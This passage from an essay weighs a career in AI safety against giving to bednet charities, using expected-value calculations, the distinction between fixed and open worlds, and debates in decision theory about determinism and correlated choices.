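2,400 / 200 = 12 lives,

which is what she would have saved in expectation if the charity could spend every dollar straight away. The argument depends on her ignorance. If she knows that the next batch is far from complete and will stay that way, her gift is worth much less. If she knows that a large donor will complete every batch regardless, she is back with the hidden zero.

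With batches this large, a donor who gave $50,000 a year for 40 years would have about an 80% chance of never completing one and so saving nobody, even though her expected total would still be about 490 lives. This would matter to someone who chose bednets because she wanted to be sure of doing some good.

In practice the batches are smaller than a province, so a sum too small to cover a whole province can still protect part of it. In the Congolese province of Kasaï-Oriental, the Against Malaria Foundation first spent $2.3 million on nets for the highest-priority health zones. GiveWell later provided another $4.9 million, which it expected the charity to spend on nets for the next zones on the list.

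### How the value of bednets depends on AI

A child saved from malaria this year will not live a full life if an AI catastrophe kills everyone in ten years, so the prospect of a catastrophe makes bednets less valuable as well as making safety work more urgent. As a simple approximation, suppose that a catastrophe would come early in the career and that only lives that continue past it count. A 50% chance of catastrophe then halves both the expected number of lives the career of giving saves and the break-even probability.

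AI could also reduce the value of bednets if its development goes well. If it helps researchers end malaria, later donations for nets will do nothing, but the children whom earlier donations saved will still be alive. If malaria ends after ten years, the donor will have given $500,000 and saved about 120 people. This figure is pessimistic because a vaccine or cure would still have to reach remote villages, and she could give to a different charity once nets were no longer useful.

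The table shows how these possibilities change the result, starting from the Congo grant's cost of $4,100 per life.

| Assumption about AI | Lives saved by giving | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| No effect on bednets | 490 | 1 in 16 million |
| 10% chance of an early catastrophe | 440 | 1 in 18 million |
| 50% chance of an early catastrophe | 240 | 1 in 33 million |
| 90% chance of an early catastrophe | 49 | 1 in 160 million |
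| Malaria ends after ten years | 120 | 1 in 66 million |
| 50% chance of an early catastrophe; otherwise malaria ends after ten years | 61 | 1 in 130 million |

Advanced AI might also let people live far longer. That would make saving a child from malaria more valuable, but it would also make saving people by preventing a catastrophe more valuable, so the break-even probability would stay roughly the same.

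When advanced AI arrives also affects the hidden zero problem. Money that a small donor frees for a billionaire does no good until the billionaire spends it. *Calculating how much small donors funge with money that will never be spent* presents a simple model of this. "Funging" here means displacing another funder's money. Suppose a large funder spends a fixed amount each year and would run out in 20 years, but advanced AI arrives in five and money is no use for charity after that. The funder will have spent only a quarter of its money by then, so a donated dollar that replaces one of the funder's dollars does a quarter of the good it seems to do. The small donor would do more good by giving to a charity that the funder was not going to support, as long as that charity is more than a quarter as effective.

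Even a person who is certain of catastrophe in ten years could do some good by giving to bednet charities. The 120 or so children she saved by then would gain an average of about five years each, or 600 years of life in all. Suppose she worked on AI safety instead and lowered the risk by 2<sup>-75</sup>. If each of the eight billion people alive would otherwise lose 40 years, her work would gain them less than a thousandth of a second in total.

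## The reply from uncertainty: we do not know which way the outcome is fixed

When Matolcsi asked Soares why he worked on AI safety at all, Soares replied that the outcome was probably "physically overdetermined one way or another", but that nobody yet knew which way. He would not have been shocked if the good and bad branches differed in weight by a factor of 2<sup>75</sup>, since that would only mean that humanity had never been "a few epileptic seizures and a well-placed thunderstorm" away from the other result.

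Matolcsi said he understood the difference between a person's uncertainty and the physical probability but was still confused. In the comments under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Soares then asked him to imagine living in a fully deterministic universe without knowing whether it would live or die. Soares asked whether he would give up on it "on the mere grounds that the answer is deterministic".

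### A settled outcome can still depend on someone's work

Extreme physical probabilities do not seem to be a reason to stop trying. If they were, nobody in a deterministic universe would have a reason to take medicine, even though medicine would cure people there just as it does here.

Suppose a doctor has a feverish patient and no test results. The patient may have a virus that will clear up without help, a bacterium that resists every drug, or a bacterium that the available antibiotic would kill. The cause was settled days ago. If it is the treatable bacterium, the patient will live if given the antibiotic and die otherwise, and this can be true even in a deterministic world. Philosophers disagree about what it means to choose in such a world, but the doctor doesn't need to resolve that question before giving the antibiotic.

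The reverse is also possible. If humanity's survival depended on a single quantum coin toss, the physical probability of survival would be 50%, but AI safety research could not change it. Whether physics has settled the outcome is therefore a separate question from whether it depends on anyone's work.

A *fixed world* is one where a single career cannot noticeably change the outcome, and an *open world* is one where it can. For all we know, ours could be either. The patient with the virus and the patient with the resistant bacterium are like fixed worlds, while the patient with the treatable bacterium is like an open one.

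A world whose outcome is still open can have terrible odds. If humanity had a 1 in 100,000 chance of survival, most people would call that world doomed. But if one researcher's career accounted for a tenth of that chance, her career would raise the probability of survival by 1 in a million. Soares seems to have had such cases in mind when he wrote of worlds where Earth only looks beyond saving.

Ben Pace doubted that the ratio of good branches to bad ones has the same implications for behavior as uncertainty about that ratio. Suppose Ann thinks half of all branches turn out well, while Bea thinks it equally likely that nearly all of them do or nearly none. Both give a good outcome about a 50% chance and should accept the same bets on it, but Matolcsi's argument gives only Bea a reason to doubt that her research is worth doing.

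### Why not knowing the direction is not enough

Suppose the doctor now learns that his patient does not have the treatable bacterium. The patient has either the virus or the resistant bacterium, and each is equally likely. The doctor is still completely unsure whether the patient will live, but he no longer has any reason to give the antibiotic.

Bea is in the same position. If a career changes nothing in a world fixed for good and nothing in a world fixed for ill, its expected effect is

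(0.5 × 0) + (0.5 × 0) = 0.

The answer is also zero if she is 90% confident of a good outcome, or 90% confident of a bad one. If the effects are tiny instead of exactly zero, the average is tiny too. Not knowing which way the outcome is fixed is therefore no reason to work on AI safety. The reply works only for someone who thinks the outcome may still be open.

Soares came close to making this argument himself. He agreed that his choices matter because of the worlds that are "sensitive to my choices", even if those worlds are deterministic. He had also said only that the outcome was *probably* overdetermined, which allows for worlds where it isn't.

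His 50/50 example about computer science left less room for a single career to matter, because one looks useless under both hypotheses. But he offered it as a simple illustration. Few people who are unsure how hard a problem is would consider only the two extremes, and including the difficulties in between makes a large difference to how much a career could matter.

Suppose that solving alignment takes some fixed but unknown number of careers, and that other people will supply 10,000. A woman considering this work thinks every number from 1 to 20,000 is equally likely, so she is 50% confident that the others will succeed without her. She also sees a 1 in 20,000 chance that the number is exactly 10,001, in which case her career decides the outcome. By her estimate, joining therefore raises the chance of success by 1 in 20,000, even if physics already determines the outcome in every case she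 is considering.

Her brother is also 50% confident that the others will succeed. But he is sure that the number is either below 5,000 or above 15,000, so his expected effect is zero. They agree about humanity's chances and disagree only about how likely the number is to fall between 5,000 and 15,000.

This seems to be the best case for Soares's reply. People are usually unsure of the direction because they are unsure of some amount, such as how much research alignment needs. They rarely have grounds for ruling out the middle, where the outcome is close, and even a very wide range leaves some probability there. If alignment could need anything from one career of research to 10<sup>20</sup>, with each factor of ten equally likely, she would be 20% confident that the others will succeed, and her expected effect would still be about 1 in 460,000.

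The example assumes, in her favor, that enough careers would always solve the problem. The outcome might instead depend on something that research does not affect, such as whether AI systems turn out to be safe by default. If she is 99.9% confident that it does, and spreads the remaining 0.1% evenly over the numbers from 1 to 20,000, her expected effect falls to 1 in 20 million. That is slightly below the 1 in 16 million needed to match a career of giving to bednet charities.

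### Averaging over possible worlds

The general method is to list the ways the world might be, multiply the credence in each by the marginal effect a career would have there, and add up the results. With credences c₁ to cₙ and marginal effects m₁ to mₙ,

expected effect = c₁m₁ + c₂m₂ + … + cₙmₙ.

This is an expected value, with possible worlds in place of possible results.

Take someone who is 45% confident that the world is fixed and will end badly, 45% confident that it is fixed and will end well, and 10% confident that it is open. Suppose that in an open world her career would lower the probability of catastrophe by 1 in a million. Then

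(0.45 × 0) + (0.45 × 0) + (0.10 × 1/1,000,000) = 1 in 10 million.

This is 1.6 times the break-even probability. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive, her career in AI safety saves 800 of them in expectation, compared with about 490 from a career of giving. She should choose AI safety if she wants to save as many lives as she can, even though she is 90% sure her work will achieve nothing.

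If her credence in open worlds is 0.1% instead of 10%, and the rest is still split evenly, the expected effect falls to 1 in a billion, or eight lives. That is about 60 times too small to justify working on AI safety, so she should give to bednet charities instead. With the other figures unchanged, the two careers are equally good when her credence in open worlds is about 6%.

The comparison so far leaves out that bednets do less good if a catastrophe is coming. The table assumes that giving is worthless in worlds that end badly and that half of the open worlds end well.

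| Kind of world | Credence | Reduction in risk there | Expected lives from the safety career | Expected lives from giving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, ends badly | 45% | None | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed, ends well | 45% | None | 0 | 220 |
| Open | 10% | 1 in a million | 800 | 24 |
| All worlds | 100% | 1 in 10 million | 800 | About 240 |

Giving does nearly all its good in worlds that were going to end well anyway, while the safety career does all its good in worlds where the outcome is still open. Neither achieves much in a doomed world. Taking this into account roughly halves the value of giving, so a credence of about 3% in open worlds is enough to make the two careers equally valuable.

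Two people who are 90% and 99.9% sure that the outcome is fixed might both call it "probably" fixed, but on these figures they should choose different careers. Soares and Matolcsi spent many comments on how extreme the physical probability is in a doomed world. A person's confidence that ours is a fixed world matters much more for choosing a career, and neither of them gave a number for that.

Any particular number would be hard to defend. Matolcsi's examples of how luck could still change things, such as an attack on Taiwan's chip industry, are reasons to put more weight on open worlds, but they don't help us choose between 5% and 50%. Most of them are also events that no safety researcher controls. Wars and elections could change the outcome even if one more research career would have almost no effect on it.

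### Where Matolcsi's bound applies

Matolcsi derived his bound from the effects of illness and other luck on how much safety work gets done. It limits how much a career can change the outcome within one world. If the less likely outcome has a physical probability of 2<sup>-75</sup> in some world, a year's work there changes that probability by at most about 2<sup>-65</sup>, and 40 years' work by at most about 1 in a billion billion. Adding that change to the fixed worlds in the table would make no visible difference.

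The bound does not apply to the average over worlds, because that average includes worlds where the physical probability is not tiny. In the example's open worlds, a career adds 1 in a million to the probability of a good outcome. Even if good outcomes are rare in those worlds, the bound requires only that about one branch in a million turns out well, which the example allows.

Soares could therefore believe that a doomed world has less than a 2<sup>-75</sup> chance of recovering, that our world is probably fixed, and that his career is still worth more than bednets. Matolcsi's argument does rule out holding all of these beliefs while also thinking that *every* world he finds plausible is that fixed. Each term in the sum would then be tiny, and so would the total, however unsure Soares was about which world he was in.

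A person has to decide whether to work on AI safety before she knows whether the outcome is fixed. She lives in one world, not in an average of several, and if the outcome in that world is fixed, her career will be useless, whatever she believed when she chose it. But her choice can still have been right, just as a doctor who doesn't yet know whether an infection is bacterial or viral can be right to give an antibiotic, even if the infection turns out to be viral and the drug does nothing.

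Supporters of bednets also rely on averages like this, since GiveWell's estimates allow for the chance that a donation buys no extra nets. GiveWell can study how funders have behaved in the past, but nobody has watched a civilization build advanced AI. There is therefore better evidence for GiveWell's credences than for anyone's credence in open worlds. This is a reason to distrust the credence we put into the formula, but it doesn't undermine the formula itself.

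### Planning on the worlds where the work matters

Assuming that the world is open does no harm when a person is choosing between two safety projects that would both be useless in a fixed world. If one project would lower the risk in open worlds by 3 in a million and the other by 1 in a million, the first is three times as good whether her credence in open worlds is 10% or 100%.

Assuming that the world is open does mislead her when she compares safety work with bednets, which also save lives in worlds that are fixed and end well. Under that assumption, her career seems to lower the risk by 1 in a million, which is 16 times the break-even probability. If her credence in open worlds is 10%, the correct multiple is 1.6. If it is 0.1%, the multiple is 0.016, and bednets do more good than safety work.

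The error grows when people repeat it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Soares works, has warned that people who face very bad odds tend to make one convenient assumption after another until they are planning for a fantasy. One commenter remembered him saying that a person can get away with making such an assumption about once. Someone who assumes four independent things, each 10% likely, is planning for a situation that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being real.

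That comment appears under *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a post that defends planning for unlikely victories. The idea comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is badly behind can work out which cards, her "outs", would still let her win, and play as if she will draw one. The post warns against betting on a single clever scheme. It recommends spending most of the time looking for outs, such as new alignment strategies or policies that would slow the race to build AI. It also defends working on one necessary part of a plan even when the other parts will probably fail.

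Several commenters objected that a card player can know what is in her deck, but nobody knows all the ways AI could turn out well. One added that if an out is just the next few turns being less devastating than expected, ordinary careful play usually beats a gamble. This is a serious problem for anyone who concludes that only a desperate plan can work, because the plan might help in the scenarios she has in mind but do damage in those where other people were about to succeed.

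Even when one more careful researcher cannot improve the outcome, a reckless person may still be able to ruin it. The averaging formula can include such damage as a negative effect. Suppose a reckless plan would lower the risk by 1 in a million in the 10% of cases where nothing else would work, but would raise it by 1 in a million in the 45% of cases where things were going well. On average, the plan raises the risk by about 1 in 3 million.

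Assuming an open world can also lead people to neglect work that would help in the other worlds. RussellThor, another commenter in the exchange with Soares, suggested that alignment might be almost impossible, with a survival chance of around 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>, or it might be easy. Even if it is easy, he put the survival chance at only about 95%, because people could still destroy themselves with AI that falls short of superintelligence. Nearly all of the remaining danger in that case comes from things alignment research would not prevent, and RussellThor asked whether Soares should work on those instead.

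The formula supports this suggestion, at least for someone who thinks those are the only two possibilities. If each is equally likely, and a career spent on the other dangers would cut the remaining 5% risk by one part in 100,000, then the career reduces the risk by 1 in 4 million on average, which is four times the break-even probability. Alignment research would achieve almost nothing in either case. RussellThor thought the outcome was much less fixed than this, which makes alignment research look better.

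People can influence more than whether humanity survives. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) distinguishes work that prevents an AI takeover from work that makes the future better if there is no takeover, such as preventing coups that rely on AI. The second kind of work is most valuable when humanity is likely to avoid a takeover without help, which is also when research on preventing takeover is least needed.

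A safer way to plan is to count every possible world and give more weight to those where the work would do more. *Timelines to what?*, a 2026 post, applies this to someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make her 40% more effective in each later year until the end of 2036, after which it would make no difference. The post starts from Greenblatt's rough guess about when people will make the decisions that matter most for AI: 15% of their importance falls before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036, and 40% later.

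If she skips the degree, she works through periods that together have 60% of the importance. If she takes it, she misses the first 15% but is 1.4 times as effective during the remaining 45%, which is equivalent to 63%, so taking the degree is slightly better.

The post then adjusts for how much one person can achieve in each period. It triples the weight of the years before 2029, mainly because fewer people are working on the problem then and it is clearer which companies and politicians matter. It divides the weight of the years after 2036 by three. Rescaled to add up to 100%, the weights become 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. Skipping the degree is now worth 87% and taking it about 60%, so she should start work at once. The post admits that its multipliers could be totally wrong, but any multiplier above 1.2 for the years before 2029 would reverse the original answer.

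Forethought is less sure that early scenarios deserve the extra weight. If AI takes longer to arrive, people who care about safety will have had more time to recruit, raise money and work out what to do. Forethought also estimates that a future without a takeover would be 30% to 50% more valuable if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 than if that happens by 2027. At 50%, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the later scenario would do as much good as cutting it by 1.5 points in the early one. A large enough difference between the scenarios' probabilities could outweigh all of these considerations.

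Some work is useful in several scenarios. Forethought gives the example of research aimed at an early arrival of AI, which also builds a community of researchers who can move to other problems if AI arrives late. Outreach to high school students is less flexible, since it would do little good if AI arrived in 2027.

An organization can also divide its staff among scenarios. *Core Views on AI Safety*, a statement by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes research meant to cover scenarios from those where safety is easy to those where it is extremely difficult. Dividing staff works less well when the scenarios call for opposite actions. Building more powerful models to study them may be reasonable if alignment is easy but disastrous if it is nearly impossible.

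A person can divide her income more easily than her career. A safety researcher who gives $10,000 a year to bednet charities for 40 years would save about 100 lives, based on GiveWell's current estimate of the cost of saving a life in the Congo. She would save them even if the outcome of AI was already fixed and her research made no difference.

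## Whether a choice can matter in a deterministic world

The reply from uncertainty assumes that in some worlds we might live in, a person's career would change the outcome. But if the world is deterministic, the past and the laws of nature settled her choice of career long before she was born. Soares's question about giving up on such a world suggests that determinism is no reason to stop trying, but explaining why is harder.

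### The idle argument

In *De Fato* (44 BC), Cicero reports what ancient philosophers called the idle argument. Suppose you are ill. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor. If you are fated not to recover, you won't, whether or not you call one. One or the other is fated, so there is no point in calling a doctor.

Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in Athens in the third century BC, believed that fate governs everything, but he rejected this argument. He replied that you may be fated to recover because a doctor treats you, in which case you are also fated to call the doctor. In Cicero's example, if the wrestler Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, it would be absurd to conclude that he will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent.

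If a patient is fated to recover, he will recover, but it doesn't follow that he would have recovered without the doctor. So it is a mistake to say that he will recover "whether or not" he sees the doctor.

### What would have happened otherwise

Chrysippus's reply works only if there is some truth about what would have happened without the doctor. This is awkward in a deterministic world, where the past and the laws of nature together allow only one choice. Wolfgang Schwarz explains the difficulty in *Decision-making under determinism*. Nobody can affect the past or the laws, so it seems that a person should hold both fixed when she compares her options, but then only one option is left. A decision theory therefore has to say what she should imagine being different.

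David Lewis's answer was to allow a very slight violation of the laws of nature when we imagine a different choice. Arif Ahmed illustrates this in *Causal Decision Theory is false* with Richard Nixon's washing machine. In the example, Nixon doesn't press the button. To work out what would have happened if he had, we imagine a world exactly like ours until just before the press, when a neuron fires in his brain that didn't fire in the actual world. Lewis called this a small miracle. The usual laws hold from then on, and an hour later the clothes are clean. So Nixon would have had clean clothes if he had pressed the button, even though the past determined that he wouldn't press it.

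In *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, Calum McNamara uses an example from Frank Jackson to explain why we should keep the past the same, rather than the laws, when we ask what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Fred stands at the edge of a roof with no net below. We would normally say that if he had jumped, he would have died. Someone might object that Fred is not suicidal and would have jumped only if there had been a net. That may be true, but it describes what his jump would have been evidence of, which doesn't help him decide whether to jump.

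The philosopher Cian Dorr thinks that if someone had chosen differently, the laws of nature would have been the same, but the past would have differed in microscopic detail at every earlier time. Nixon's clothes would have been clean on his account too.

### Ahmed's bet on the past

Ahmed thinks that causal decision theory (CDT) gives plainly bad advice in a case called Betting on the Past. Billy offers Suzie, who is certain that determinism is true, a choice of two bets. She raises her hand to take one and lowers it to take the other. Both are bets on P, the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she will now lower her hand.

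| Suzie's choice | If P is true | If P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise her hand | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Lower her hand | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

If Suzie lowers her hand, then the distant past determined that she would, so P is true and she wins $1. If she raises it, P is false and she loses $1. Lowering it is clearly better, and everyone Ahmed asked, in philosophy seminars and in pubs, agreed. But CDT seems to recommend raising it:

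1. Nothing Suzie does now can affect the state of the world in 10 million BC.
2. Suppose that she is in fact going to lower her hand, so P is true. If she raised it instead, there would be a small miracle in her brain, but the distant past would be the same. P would therefore still be true, and she would win $10 instead of $1.
3. Suppose that she is in fact going to raise her hand, so P is false. If she lowered it instead, P would still be false, and she would lose $10 instead of $1.
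4. She doesn't yet know which she will do. If her credence in P is p, the expected value of raising her hand is 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1. The expected value of lowering it is p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10.
5. Raising her hand is therefore worth $9 more, whatever p is.

The calculation wrongly includes the $10 prize. Suzie could win it only if something broke the laws of nature, and she is certain that nothing will. Ahmed compares raising her hand to betting against those laws.

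Ahmed's own solution is evidential decision theory (EDT). Raising her hand would be evidence that she was about to lose a dollar, so on EDT she should lower it. Most supporters of CDT refuse to switch because of Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains either $1 million or nothing. A person can take the closed box alone or both boxes. Yesterday a predictor who is right 99% of the time put the million in the closed box only if she expected the person to take only that box.

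On EDT, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000, because leaving the $1,000 is strong evidence that the million is there. Supporters of CDT answer that the million is already either there or not, and taking both boxes gets $1,000 more in either case. They would like a theory on which people should take both boxes and Suzie should lower her hand. Adam Elga, in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, argues that it is hard to get both results, because the reasoning that favors taking both boxes also favors Suzie raising her hand.

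### Ways of repairing the theory

Some philosophers deny that Suzie has a decision to make. In *Causal Decision Theory and Determinism*, Alexander Pruss (2010) argues that someone who is sure of determinism cannot consistently deliberate, because one of the two values she is trying to compare is undefined. If he is right, she cannot consistently decide either to make an effort or to give up.

James Joyce makes the narrower claim that people can make real decisions in a deterministic world, but not when the payoffs depend on the facts that determine what they will do. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, find even this too strong. They describe a bet with such payoffs, on which Barbara is nearly certain she would lose 100 and Ian is nearly certain he would win 200. Surely a decision theory should give them different advice.

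Sandgren and Williamson keep CDT but tell people to ignore some of the things that would happen. Their example is Simone, who is convinced of determinism and can bet on a proposition about the past. She wins a car worth $10,000 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. She is 99% confident that it is true, so by the usual calculation the bet is worth

(0.99 × $10,000) − (0.01 × $10) ≈ $9,900.

But Simone also knows that if the proposition is true, it and the laws of nature determine that she will not bet, so she could win the car only by breaking those laws. Sandgren and Williamson say she should cross out that outcome and recalculate with what remains. Betting is then worth −$10 and refusing is worth nothing, so she should refuse. Similarly, Suzie should cross out both of the $10 outcomes, which leaves a loss of $1 for raising her hand and a gain of $1 for lowering it.

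This rule doesn't change ordinary choices. Someone who believes in determinism knows that some of the results she is considering would require a miracle, but she usually has no idea which, so she keeps considering them all. Sandgren and Williamson don't settle how sure she must be that a result would require a miracle before she rules it out.

Toby Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, accepts that the rule handles Ahmed's examples but doubts that it always favors taking both boxes. The rule seems most likely to fail when the laws of nature guarantee that the predictor is right. Taking both boxes and finding the million would then require a miracle, so a person following the rule would exclude that outcome and take only the closed box.

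Solomon thinks every solution has a serious drawback. According to *Causal decision theory's predetermination problem* (2021), a supporter of CDT can assume, against the evidence, that nothing has predetermined her choice. She can stop insisting that people should always take both boxes. Or she can count impossible outcomes and give the wrong advice about Ahmed's bets.

Boris Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, is willing to stop insisting on both boxes. He thinks a person should hold fixed everything that her decision does not causally affect, including both the past and the laws. She should then judge each option on the assumption that it is compatible with all of those facts. If she is certain that they determine her choice, this is the same as following EDT. If she is certain that they don't, it is the same as following CDT. If she is unsure, the value of an option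 is a weighted average:

value = w × (value according to EDT) + (1 − w) × (value according to CDT).

Here w is her credence that those facts determine her choice, given that the option is possible. Each theory's value is calculated using that theory's assumption about whether the facts determine her choice.

Suzie is certain of determinism, so she should follow EDT and lower her hand. In Newcomb's problem, even a small credence in determinism can make taking one box the better choice. Suppose someone has 1% credence that the past and the laws determine her choice, and thinks that if they do, they are equally likely to determine either choice. Then w is about 0.5%. If she also thinks the million is equally likely to be there or not, taking one box is worth about $502,000 and taking both about $499,000. On Kment's view, a person who takes determinism at all seriously may have to consider what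 her choice is evidence of, including what it suggests about others who reason as she does.

Kment's view also has an odd consequence. If the chooser is certain that the past makes her choice 99.99% likely but does not quite determine it, she should take both boxes. If she becomes certain that the past does determine it, the value of taking one box jumps from $500,000 to $990,000. Kment accepts the jump because what she should assume about the closed box changes just as suddenly.

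McNamara attributes the problem to the miracles in Lewis's account instead. On that account, any change to the present would have required a violation of a deterministic law. In an example from Dorr, a philosopher named Frank has spent his career defending such a law, which is in fact true. If someone had merely handed Frank some water, the law would have been false and his life's work mistaken, a conclusion nobody would normally accept.

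McNamara concludes that what we should hold fixed depends on which question is at issue. In Newcomb's problem, the question is how much money is in the closed box, and holding the answer fixed favors taking both boxes. But McNamara's version of Suzie's bet raises two questions, one about the distant past and one about the laws of nature, and Suzie cannot hold both answers fixed while considering both options. McNamara therefore holds neither fixed, and the result agrees with EDT. This approach gives the popular answer in both cases, but only if we can say which questions a problem raises. Someone could also ask in Newcomb's problem whether the predictor was right, and holding that answer fixed would favor taking one box. McNamara excludes this question because its answer probably depends causally on the person's choice.

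### Causing an outcome and making a difference to it

Brian Hedden would replace causal decision theory (CDT) with his counterfactual decision theory, which evaluates an option by what would happen if a person chose it, whether or not her choice would cause it. One of his reasons, which McNamara quotes, is that facts beyond a person's causal control can still entail what she does. If she had to hold all such facts fixed, some of her options would be impossible, and she could not assign them a value.

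In Hedden's version of Ahmed's bet, the bet is on the proposition that the past and the laws, whatever they are, determine that a person will choose the winning option. She controls neither the past nor the laws, so Hedden thinks that CDT again favors the losing option, although McNamara doubts that it does. If she considers only what would happen, she would lose $1 by choosing the losing option. The proposition would then be false, because it entails that she chooses the other option. It doesn't matter that she would not have *caused* it to be false.

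The distinction between causing an outcome and making a difference to it also applies to good outcomes that will happen anyway. Kment imagines that you and Mary each have a button. If either of you presses today, a Department of World Improvement will make the world better tomorrow, and any later press does nothing. Your button disappears at 8 p.m., and you are certain that Mary will press hers shortly afterwards, whatever you do. All of this happens deterministically.

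If you press, you cause the world to improve, because your signal arrives first. A person who wanted above all to cause good outcomes would therefore press. But the world will improve just as much if you don't, so someone who cares only about the result has no reason to press. Counterfactual decision theory implies the same, because it compares what would happen if you pressed with what would happen if you did not. Most formal versions of CDT agree, since they too rely on what would happen. Ahmed makes a similar point about an assassin with an equally skilled backup. In deciding whether to fire, the assassin should compare two futures in which the victim dies.

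### Determinism and robustness

An outcome is *robust* if it would be the same whatever a person did. The washing machine and the Department's button are equally deterministic, but only the button has a robust outcome.

| Deterministic system | If the person presses | If she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Washing machine | Clean clothes | Dirty clothes |
| Department's button | The world improves | The world improves |

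Pressing the Department's button is pointless because Mary is going to press hers. If she had no button, whether the world improved would depend on whether you pressed yours, even though the laws of physics would be just as deterministic.

Lewis, Ahmed, Sandgren and Williamson, Kment, McNamara and Hedden disagree about some unusual bets because the payoffs depend on the same facts that determine the bettor's choice. But each of their theories implies that someone who wants clean clothes should press the button on the washing machine, and hardly anyone chooses a career for payoffs like those in the bets. Determinism is therefore not a reason to think that effort is pointless, unless Pruss is right that nobody who is sure of determinism can deliberate.

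Averaging over possible worlds works here too. If you are 99% confident that Mary will press, and you can't affect whether she does, then pressing your own button adds one percentage point to the probability that the world improves.

Matolcsi's objection is better than the idle argument because his comparison of lucky and unlucky branches gives a reason to think the outcome is robust. Nobody can make that comparison in a deterministic world with no branches, and one person's work could still decide the outcome there. To find out whether it does, we would need to know how the outcome comes about.

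## The reply from correlated decisions

Suppose a person looks into how the outcome comes about and becomes convinced that it is already fixed in her world, so her work on AI safety would change nothing there. But people in other worlds, where the outcome is still open, may face the same choice and think about it the same way. If she decides to work on safety, they probably do too, and some of them may make a difference.

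In the comments under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi imagined Soares replying that his own actions were "logically correlated" with those of people whose world "really is on the edge". Matolcsi thought Soares could not consistently use this argument, because Soares had just dismissed a similar one.

This reply works only if the other worlds are real and the person deciding cares what happens to the people who live there. When someone averages over fixed and open worlds, she is considering ways our own world might be, only one of which is actual. Correlated decisions require actual people making decisions elsewhere, in other quantum branches or in distant parts of a very large universe.

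### How decision theories treat people who think alike

*Correlated decisions* are decisions by different people that tend to match because the people reason alike, though neither decision causes the other. Greene and Levinstein (2020), in *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides*, give the example of Aomame and her psychological twin, who cannot communicate and must each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $5, and if both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $10 and the other gets nothing.

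On CDT, Aomame should defect. She cannot affect what her twin does, and defecting earns her $5 more if her twin cooperates and $1 more if her twin defects. On EDT, she should cooperate, because her own cooperation is strong evidence of her twin's. If she is 99% sure that they will choose alike, cooperating has an expected value of $4.95 and defecting $1.09.

*Functional decision theory* (FDT), which Soares developed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, also favors cooperating. Someone who follows it treats her choice as the output of a way of reasoning, and considers what would happen if that way of reasoning gave a different output wherever anyone uses it. Aomame's twin reasons the same way she does, so if that reasoning led Aomame to cooperate, it would lead her twin to cooperate too.

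EDT and FDT disagree about some other correlations. In another of Greene and Levinstein's examples, a gene protects people from kidney disease and also makes them likely to take vitamins, which do nothing for the kidneys. According to EDT, a person should take the vitamins because taking them is a sign of good health. According to FDT, she should save her money because her reasoning doesn't affect which genes she has.

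| Theory | How she works out the probability of each result | Aomame | Vitamins |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Counts only what her act would cause | Defect | Skip them |
| EDT | Treats her act as evidence | Cooperate | Take them |
| FDT | Supposes that her way of reasoning led to that act wherever anyone uses it | Cooperate | Skip them |

If a safety worker is certain that the outcome in her own world is fixed, her work is worth nothing under CDT, but it may be worth a great deal under EDT or FDT, depending on how many people reason as she does in worlds where the outcome is still open.

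Greene and Levinstein leave open how alike two people have to be, and let moral theorists set the standard partly according to the verdicts they want. That may be acceptable in a theory of why people should not free-ride. It is less helpful to someone choosing a career by the number of lives it saves, because she needs to know how often other people's choices actually match hers.

### Weak correlation with a great many people

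Few people have a psychological twin. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) starts from a 20-player game adapted from one by Douglas Hofstadter. Each player can either give every other player $2 or keep $5. If everyone gives, each player gets $38, and if everyone keeps, each gets $5. A player earns $5 more by keeping, whatever the others do, so the case for giving depends on how strongly the players' choices match.

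Oesterheld doubts that people on Earth resemble each other closely enough for correlations between their decisions to matter much. But if the universe is large enough, even weak correlations add up. If a person's choice makes each of a billion others one percentage point more likely to choose the same way, she can expect ten million more of them to do so.

He is mainly interested in people with different values, who could all gain by helping one another. He sees little need to cooperate with near-copies, because they mostly want the same things already. Safety workers who all want to save lives are similar to near-copies in this way. If each person's work adds to the total separately, they do best when each does the most good she can where she is, and correlation doesn't change which work does the most good.

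### One person and a thousand

Suppose a career in AI safety lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 in a million, as in the earlier example of an open world. If eight billion lives are at stake, that career saves 8,000 lives in expectation, compared with about 490 for a career of giving to bednet charities. If a thousand people make the same choice, both totals are a thousand times as large, so safety work still saves about 16 times as many lives in expectation.

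The result is different if safety work succeeds only when enough people do it. Suppose a thousand careers together would lower the risk by 1 in 1,000, but 999 would achieve nothing.

| Choice | Expected lives, one person alone | Expected lives, 1,000 correlated people |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work, each career helps separately | 8,000 | 8 million |
| Safety work, useless below 1,000 careers | 0 | 8 million |
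| Giving to bednet charities | 490 | 490,000 |

In the second row, correlation reverses the ranking. A person who expects to work alone should give to bednet charities, but should work on safety if their choice is correlated with those of 999 others. The commenter mattmacdermott made a similar suggestion to Matolcsi, that if one life's work can't make a difference but many can, a person may have the same reasons to work on alignment as to vote, such as accepting a decision theory other than CDT.

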